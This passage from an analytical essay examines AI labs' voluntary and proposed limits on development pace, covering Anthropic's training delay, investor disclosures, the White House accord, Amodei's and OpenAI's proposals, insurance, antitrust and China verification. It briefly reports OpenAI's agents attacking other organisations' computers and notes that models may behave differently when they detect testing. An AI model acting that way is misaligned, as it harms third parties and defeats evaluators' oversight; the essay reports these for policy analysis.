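The progress lost depends on how much better the new model is. If it would make research 20 percent faster than the old one, 14 days without it set research back by a little over two days. If it would double the speed of research, the setback is seven days. So the rule sets research back most when AI is speeding up its own development fastest, which is the situation Amodei wants to slow down.

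But the same research can often improve both safety and ability. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to customers. Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety and which as ability. The Tech Trenches critic notes that Amodei does not say that anyone checks whether the company keeps to the 14 days, or that anyone publishes a record of which projects used the new model. Amodei calls the rule an experiment.

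### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors, on 26 October 2026. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company warned of falling behind competitors and said pauses in training could delay revenue. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that it also warned that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar safety measures. In that case, Anthropic would bear the losses from its caution and the public would still face much of the danger.

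Investors also heard about the opposite risk, that Anthropic might develop models too quickly to put adequate safety measures in place, which could lead to accidents, regulation and a damaged reputation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Companies have a legal incentive to mention every danger they can think of, so a long list of risks does not show that managers expect them. Still, the warnings make it harder for shareholders to complain later that nobody told them safety could cost them money.

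By a rough calculation, Anthropic can afford to release a new model six weeks late. It took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If the model would raise sales by a fifth, the delay would cost about $1.6 billion in revenue. The company had more than $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June. Permanently losing customers to a faster rival would cost far more, and that loss is harder to estimate.

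Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the company plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. As he reads the prospectus, Anthropic will work with embedded evaluators whether or not its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also says the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Five weeks later, Amodei asked Congress to limit how fast AI improves AI.

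A company can believe that it must automate its research as long as its rivals do and still prefer a law that slows everyone. But the prospectus gives shareholders a reason to expect the company to move fast whenever there is no such law. The delay that Anthropic disclosed in the same document is a small exception.

### Did the market reward caution?

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent to $106.45 on 30 November, the day Amodei published his essay, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Several other things were pushing the price up, so the rise may not mean that investors approved of the delay.

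MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was due to add Anthropic to its global indexes at the end of that day's trading, so index funds had to buy the stock, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. Other traders knew this more than a week in advance and could buy first. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that the price had risen by roughly 11 percent on the previous trading day and by another 3 percent before the market opened on Monday.

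*AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, reports that several banks had also just advised clients to buy the shares, and that bargain hunters had moved in after the price fell below the $83 at which Anthropic first sold them. The site attributes part of the rise to the essay, which it says eased some investors' worries about how carefully the company develops its models. Index buying probably explains part of the rise too, but we can't say how much because nobody has separated these causes.

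Investors also knew about the delay, or could have known, before Amodei wrote anything. It had been in the prospectus for five weeks, so much of its effect should already have been in the price.

Even if the delay had been news, its effect might have been too small to notice. In Gan's model, a lab that arrives a month late loses 2.75 percent of its expected value, which suggests a loss of about 4 percent for six weeks. A change of that size is hard to detect in a share price that moves by 11 percent one day and 16 percent the next. The rise therefore shows only that a company can announce a short delay without frightening its shareholders away, not that caution is profitable or that investors thought the delay was a sham.

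### What did not slow down

Anthropic kept releasing products during its period of caution. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's proposals, reports that Anthropic has since paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

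Anthropic was also improving its models faster than before. Researchers from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October. They estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. They thought Anthropic's own use of AI probably accounted for around 80 percent of the acceleration.

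A six-week delay removes only a small part of this acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before and the delay stops it completely for six weeks of the year, the company would still make 92 weeks of progress at its old pace in the remaining 46. That is 77 percent more than it used to make in a year, or 15 percent more with METR's lowest estimate. The real slowdown is smaller because other research continues during the delay.

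METR finished its work before the delay began to have any effect, so its estimate doesn't show whether the delay worked. The estimate is also uncertain because METR found the staff interviews very hard to interpret, and because Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Still, Anthropic let outsiders measure something that embarrassed it a little, which is a modest form of openness.

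Google did not visibly slow down. Demis Hassabis, who chairs its AI laboratory, said in September that Amodei's essay pointed towards the right path. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google may have tested each of them carefully, and Hassabis had endorsed a direction without agreeing to a date. But a company that delayed its own model in November could see a rival gaining ground that month.

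### How the cases compare

| Case | What the company gave up | Could outsiders check? | How long did it last? | Did rivals follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | No known pause | They could read the policy | 2023 to February 2026 | Some published weaker policies |
| Mythos withheld | Part of a lead of several months | Yes, after the announcement in April | About four months | Partly, by releasing some models in stages |
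| Limits on military use | Government contracts and goodwill | Mostly, because the dispute was public | Throughout months of conflict | OpenAI took the work and claimed similar limits |
| OpenAI's August pause | At least two weeks of some training | Hardly | Until late August | Anthropic paused some training after its own incidents |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Sales of one model | Yes | Astra 6.2 was out by early December | No clear sign |
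| Anthropic's staff transfers | New features and some research on abilities | Hardly | Unknown | No clear sign |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks | Only with inside access | Until January at the earliest | Google kept releasing models |

Anthropic risked billions of dollars to keep its limits on military use, and OpenAI gave up a model that was nearly ready to sell. Both acted without waiting for a law, so competition doesn't make all voluntary restraint impossible.

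The sacrifices that slowed development were much smaller and lasted weeks or a few months. Rivals seem to have copied mainly the practices that let a company keep selling its products, such as staged release.

Anthropic could face a harder decision in January. It has promised to wait longer if its security is still not good enough. Google and OpenAI would meanwhile be selling newer models and reducing its lead, so another six weeks of delay would cost it more than the first six did.

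## What would make restraint hold against competition?

The economist Thomas Schelling began a 1973 paper with a remark that an unnamed hockey player made to *Newsweek*. Even after Ted Green of the Boston Bruins fractured his skull, hardly anyone in the National Hockey League wore a helmet. The player said that going without one was foolish, but that he did it because the others did. He added that if the league made helmets compulsory, everyone would wear one and nobody would mind.

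A hockey player who wears a helmet may see a little less than his opponents, which puts him at a disadvantage. If everyone wears one, that disadvantage disappears and all the players are safer. A player could therefore consistently choose to play without a helmet and vote for a rule requiring everyone to wear one. The National Hockey League adopted such a rule in 1979, but only for new players, and the last player without a helmet retired in 1997.

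An AI company can likewise race and ask for limits without contradicting itself, because a delay that also binds its rivals sets it back far less than one it takes alone. But it may still be doing wrong, because it exposes other people to danger while it waits for a law, whereas a hockey player without a helmet mostly endangers himself.

### Is the request sincere?

A company can sincerely want limits on AI while racing its competitors, even if it might profit from those limits. Its actions when a rule is close to being adopted are better evidence of its sincerity. If a hockey player praised helmets to reporters while his agent lobbied the league against requiring them, his teammates would have good reason to doubt him.

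Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports such an accusation from Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI. He says Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October 2026. It would have overridden certain state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they threatened imminent catastrophe. But in his essay of 30 November, Amodei asked for states to be free in most areas to go further than federal law, and for the government to be able to block models before the danger is imminent.

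Bullock thinks Anthropic's people would call the draft a mistake, an explanation he finds implausible. A kinder explanation is that the company backed the only bill it thought could pass. That would explain its support for a weak bill better than its support for one that takes powers away from the states. Anthropic did endorse California's AI safety law in 2025, though the law required little the company wasn't already doing.

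As a fair test, Bullock proposes that someone write the strong federal bill that Amodei's essay describes and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports the bill. Amodei has promised to make such legislation one of his top priorities.

A company can also show insincerity by refusing to make a sacrifice unrelated to how fast its rivals move. The media scholar Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. The listing is weaker evidence of insincerity than the lobbying, because a company that wants the race slowed might still need the money to keep up.

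### The White House accord

The measures that governments and companies have proposed for AI differ in much the same way as three options open to a hockey league. The league could publish every head injury, which would inform people, or make players pay for the injuries they cause, which would make causing harm more expensive. Only requiring helmets would remove the advantage players gain by going without them.

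On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the accord's text. Each company must monitor its models for dangerous abilities and make sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor must check that these controls work. An independent committee of the board must receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

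Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own examiner, much as borrowers choose their credit rating agency. Amodei compares outside evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf objects that banks listen to their supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties, and the accord has none.

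The accord also sets no limit on speed. Gan applies his model of three racing labs and finds that the accord does not slow them, because each lab still gains as much from arriving first. The audits could still make development safer at any given speed if they lead companies to put more effort into safety.

The signatories wrote that it may make sense over time to turn these steps into law, and they agreed to meet regularly to update their standards.

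### Amodei's five principles

Amodei wants Congress to go much further. His outline for a law has five parts:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a model's training, internal use or sale if the risk was unacceptable.
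3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A significantly more capable model could not help to build later frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen this wait substantially.
5. An agency would set thresholds of capability and block any model that passed one without matching improvements in safety and security.

The fourth and fifth principles deal directly with pace. The fourth concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models, which companies already do to some extent. Amodei worries most about the extreme form, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from getting out of control.

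Suppose a model could build a better successor in a week. With no legal wait, a company could go through 52 generations in a year. With a 60-day wait, each generation would take 67 days, so the company could complete about five a year, and with a 90-day wait, fewer than four. A company that needs six months for each generation would be slowed much less, because its researchers could use the previous model during the wait. So the legal wait, like Anthropic's own 14-day one, slows research most once machines do most of the work.

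*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports estimates of this effect from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, would postpone these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. Its six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days. Lifland stresses that all these figures are very uncertain.

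His estimate for the legal wait is also generous, because it applies the rule to every small improvement, while Amodei's rule covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company might release ten models, each slightly better than the last, and argue that none of them had to wait. To prevent this, the agency would need to compare each model with the last one released after a full wait.

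The fifth principle could slow development more, but it depends on tests that work. Common Dreams reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue nobody knows how to determine reliably what a model might do. Case-by-case approval could then let companies continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Their organisation would rather cap the computing power companies may use for AI research.

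A cap on computing power is easier to check than a safety test, but it also stops harmless research, and models under the cap can become more dangerous as methods become more efficient. Safety tests measure danger more directly, but a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Because current tests are poor, the cap looks like the safer place to start, though it is less precise.

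### OpenAI's ceiling

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's essay. It wants limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. It also wants companies to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The company's reason for the limits, quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, is that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

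People Matters reports that OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which it calls its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. A score of eight means the model is, on average, as unsure about what comes next as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. The first threshold would concern monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing.

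Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, may help to rank models, but it can't show when AI surpasses people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that fairly small language models already predicted text better than humans did, though those models were not superintelligent. A company can also make a model much more useful by giving it tools or training it to complete tasks, without making it better at predicting text.

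OpenAI's proposal sets a threshold that companies may not pass until they prove that their safeguards work, whereas Amodei's wait limits how quickly they may advance. With a threshold alone, companies could still race to reach it first. But any company that wanted to go beyond it would have a commercial reason to invest in safety.

### Which existing laws affect pace?

The European Union's AI Act covers models that took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. Their makers must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue for breaking these rules, and it can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The Act could delay a release in Europe, but it does not limit how quickly a company builds its next model.

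New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The bill that the legislature first passed would also have forbidden releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that prohibition. A repeated violation can cost a developer $3 million, about what Anthropic took in every 24 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

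According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would write the New York law, California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law. The company went further in September, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked for mandatory national requirements based on what models can do and promised to keep supporting state legislation until Congress acts. But safety plans and incident reports mainly inform outsiders, and a company can publish both without slowing down.

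The proposal that would most affect the pace of AI development is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI until comprehensive federal rules were in place.

### Making the danger expensive

Governments can also let companies set their own pace and make them pay for the harm they cause. Amodei, as Mowshowitz quotes him, wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have obeyed every regulation. But he does not think liability alone is enough. Courts judge reasonable care partly by what other companies do, so if all of them shorten their tests, a victim may struggle to show that short tests are careless.

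A company also cannot pay more in damages than it is worth. Compulsory insurance gets around this limit by charging for the risk in advance. The company in the earlier example was worth $50 billion and declined a $2 billion safety programme that would have cut its chance of doing $200 billion of harm from 3 percent to 1 percent. If the law made it insure itself for $150 billion, a fair premium would be $4.5 billion a year without the programme and $1.5 billion with it. The company would save $3 billion by spending $2 billion, so it would adopt the programme.

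This works only if the insurer can tell whether the company has adopted the programme. Otherwise adopting it doesn't lower the premium, and the company has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, because the insurer now pays for accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers do enough to outweigh it. In some industries they have enforced safety codes, paid for safety research and even lobbied for stricter laws. In others they have charged too little to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking.

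Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt people who aren't a company's customers, because customers already punish it for ordinary defects. He recommends a law that requires insurance only for catastrophic risks and leads the main AI developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. A company could not meet the requirement with an insurer it alone owned, because it would still bear the risk itself. Trout works for a firm in the AI insurance business, though he says it did not fund this research.

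Joint ownership would give each company a reason to inspect the others, since a rival's accident would raise its own costs. American nuclear companies have such an arrangement. The law requires each to buy about $500 million of private insurance for a site, and if an accident cost more than that, all of them would contribute to a pool of about $16 billion. But the law also limits what they would have to pay beyond the pool, which protects the industry from the largest claims.

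Insurance cannot cover extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages when a smaller accident could easily have become a catastrophe. If an AI system did $100 million of damage but had a one in a thousand chance of doing $10 trillion, its maker would owe another $10 billion. But a jury would have to estimate that chance, and American courts rarely allow punitive damages a hundred times as large as the actual harm.

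Even perfect insurance would not reduce the reward for being first. It would make hurrying more expensive, but a company that expects leadership to be worth hundreds of billions of dollars may pay the premium and hurry anyway.

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | What it changes | Does it slow development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Companies' internal checks | No |
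| New York and California laws | New York's starts in January 2027 | What outsiders know | No |
| EU AI Act | In force | The cost of selling an unsafe model in Europe | Only by holding up a release |
| Liability and compulsory insurance | Liability exists, the insurance rule is a proposal | Who pays for harm | Indirectly |
| OpenAI's limits | Proposal | How capable a model may be | Only near the limit |
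| Amodei's thresholds | Proposal | Which models a company may train, use or sell | Yes, if the tests are strict |
| Amodei's wait | Proposal | How soon a model may help to build the next | Yes, by a few months |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Bill in Congress | Whether anyone may build superintelligence | Yes, it stops it |

### Who would write the rules?

In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and argued that its campaign for regulation was hurting start-ups. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published in Tech Policy Press, Karpf observes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and a rule that freezes everyone's position would benefit the leader.

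Amodei replies that the rules he supports apply entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies. Whether that is true depends on the threshold the law sets. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes a critic who says that sample legislation from Anthropic defines a frontier model as one that took 10^25 operations to train. Today's largest models take about 10^27, a hundred times as many, and the California and New York laws start at 10^26. If the critic is right, Anthropic's version would cover many companies that are nowhere near the frontier, and the cost of audits would burden a small developer far more than it would Anthropic. Congress could address this objection by raising the threshold.

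The wait before a new model can help build the next is poorly suited to regulatory capture, because it does most harm to the company with the best model and the most automated research. Anthropic is a leading candidate on both counts. A follower loses less because its newest model adds less to what is already available. A large company could more easily turn licences and audits to its advantage than this wait.

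Another form of the objection concerns the regulators. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video start-up, says Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could shut it down. Hot Air doubts that anyone outside the frontier companies has the expertise to audit them, which would mean the auditors came from the same small circle. The nuclear industry had a similar problem, and it helped that a separate government agency had its own inspectors at every plant. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year, an amount Anthropic takes in about every 11 hours at its third-quarter rate.

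### May rivals agree to slow down?

The three leading American companies could in theory agree among themselves to slow down, without Congress. But American competition law forbids agreements that restrain trade, and an agreement to postpone better products looks very much like one. Good intentions may not be a defence. An engineers' society once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering leads to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the ban in 1978 and refused to consider the argument that competition itself was unsafe.

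Companies have lawful ways around antitrust limits on cooperation. Rivals may jointly ask for a law, even one that would reduce competition, and then obey it together. They can usually share safety research. Congress could exempt an agreement on the pace of development, and the Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan. Each company may also watch its rivals and match their restraint without any agreement, as the two companies do in Fudenberg and Koh's model, though regulators have sometimes treated a public invitation to match as an offence.

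So competition law gives executives a legitimate reason to ask for a rule instead of privately agreeing with rivals to slow down. Each company can still legally slow down on its own, so the law doesn't excuse executives who fail to do that.

### China and the length of the lead

An American law would not bind Chinese companies. Hot Air reports that they published powerful new models nearly every month in 2026, and that one from Moonshot AI in early November came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. Just before Amodei's September essay, 33 researchers, most from Chinese universities and laboratories, published a road map towards AI that improves the methods used to build its successors.

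Amodei answers that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and that tighter controls on advanced chips can slow China down. He estimates the lead at 6 to 12 months at most. On that estimate he is right about the legal wait, because American companies would probably still be ahead if it postponed automated AI research by two months. If the lead is only two months, as the index might suggest, that delay would use up all of it. However, a single index is not a good measure of a national lead, and Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips for automating research.

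The AI Futures Project raises nearly the opposite objection, that a slowdown short enough to preserve the lead is too short to make AI safe. Lifland thinks the risk will become very small only after many years of slower development, because researchers are not close to knowing with confidence how to align superintelligence. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. He would resume only if China was determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

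The dispute depends on how long the safety work will take. Amodei has said an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. That is longer than the lead he describes, and several times longer than the delay the legal wait he proposes would probably cause. If he is right about the time needed, his domestic proposals are a useful beginning, but most of the safety he hopes for would still have to come from an agreement with China or from controls that hold China back.

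China's position is unclear. Its AI safety framework warns about recursive self-improvement, according to Hot Air. Yet its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September essay as fearmongering, and the state-run *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook". Amodei proposed both cooperation and chip controls in the essay, and Chinese officials may have a low opinion of a partner who offers both. The two governments have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but that is much less than agreeing to a common limit.

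### What inspectors would have to see

Neither government would accept a limit on AI unless it could catch the other breaking it. Inspectors would first need to know where the advanced chips are. A few factories make most of them, so governments could track sales and compare them with what each data centre declares. They could also look for undeclared centres by checking electricity use and heat. Tracking chips will become harder as China makes more of its own.

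Then inspectors would need to know what the chips are doing. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly save snapshots of any model they are training. Inspectors could later rerun short parts of the training and check that the results matched what the company had declared. They could examine a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If a forbidden training run used 1 percent of a country's declared chips, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one chip used in that run.

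They would also have to do this without stealing secrets. As a precedent, under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American and Soviet inspectors lived outside one of the other country's missile plants for 13 years. They checked vehicles leaving the gates that were large enough to carry a banned missile, and did not need to roam the factory. The equivalent for AI would be a device that confirms how much computing a data centre has used for training without revealing anything about the model. IFP recommends that government and industry jointly build such tools, test them on real hardware and construct one fully verifiable data centre to show that they work.

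Some limits would be much easier to verify than others. Inspectors could check a cap on computing power by counting and sampling. To check Amodei's wait, they would have to know what a new model was being used for, since the same computers can run it for a customer or a researcher designing its successor. A rule that works inside one country, where evaluators can visit the office and talk to staff, might therefore be useless in a treaty.

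Finally, inspectors would have to detect a breach before the cheater benefited. A country that secretly built a tenth more missiles gained little, but if AI can improve itself quickly, a few months of secret work might give a decisive lead. A treaty might then have to keep everyone well below the dangerous level, so that inspectors had time to discover cheating before anyone reached it. No government can do all of this yet.

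### From conviction to rule

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were asking for the ability to slow down, and left open when anyone should use it. IFP examined the argument and found good evidence that companies are automating more of their research, but less evidence about how much this will speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. It still concluded that governments should prepare.

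Within about two months, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were publicly calling for a slower pace. The letter may have helped, because these companies compete hard for the people who signed it. But OpenAI's agents also attacked other organisations' computers that July, and such an incident can change an executive's mind faster than a petition. Employees could put more pressure on the companies by refusing to work on particular projects, though many own shares whose value depends on those projects.

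Some investors could also help, because they have less reason to race than the companies do. An index fund that owns shares in both Anthropic and Google loses little when one takes customers from the other, but it loses on both if a catastrophe ruins the industry. Such a fund ought to prefer a common rule, but it has little power to bring one about because the founders of both companies control most of the votes, and so far investors have mainly received a long list of warnings.

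Voters have the most power to turn the case for restraint into law, and most of them think AI is moving too fast. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, links the timing of Amodei's November essay to the Democrats' takeover of Congress in January 2027. But Trump opposes a slowdown, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses, so supporters of a speed limit would need many Republican votes. Polls suggest that Republican voters might not object to a limit, but few people choose a senator based on AI policy.

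The moral argument for restraint has spread fairly easily from employees to executives, and then into essays, safety plans and an accord signed by the president. It has stalled where agreement would slow someone down. New York's legislators dropped the clause that could have stopped a release, and the accord's signatories left out the pace of development.
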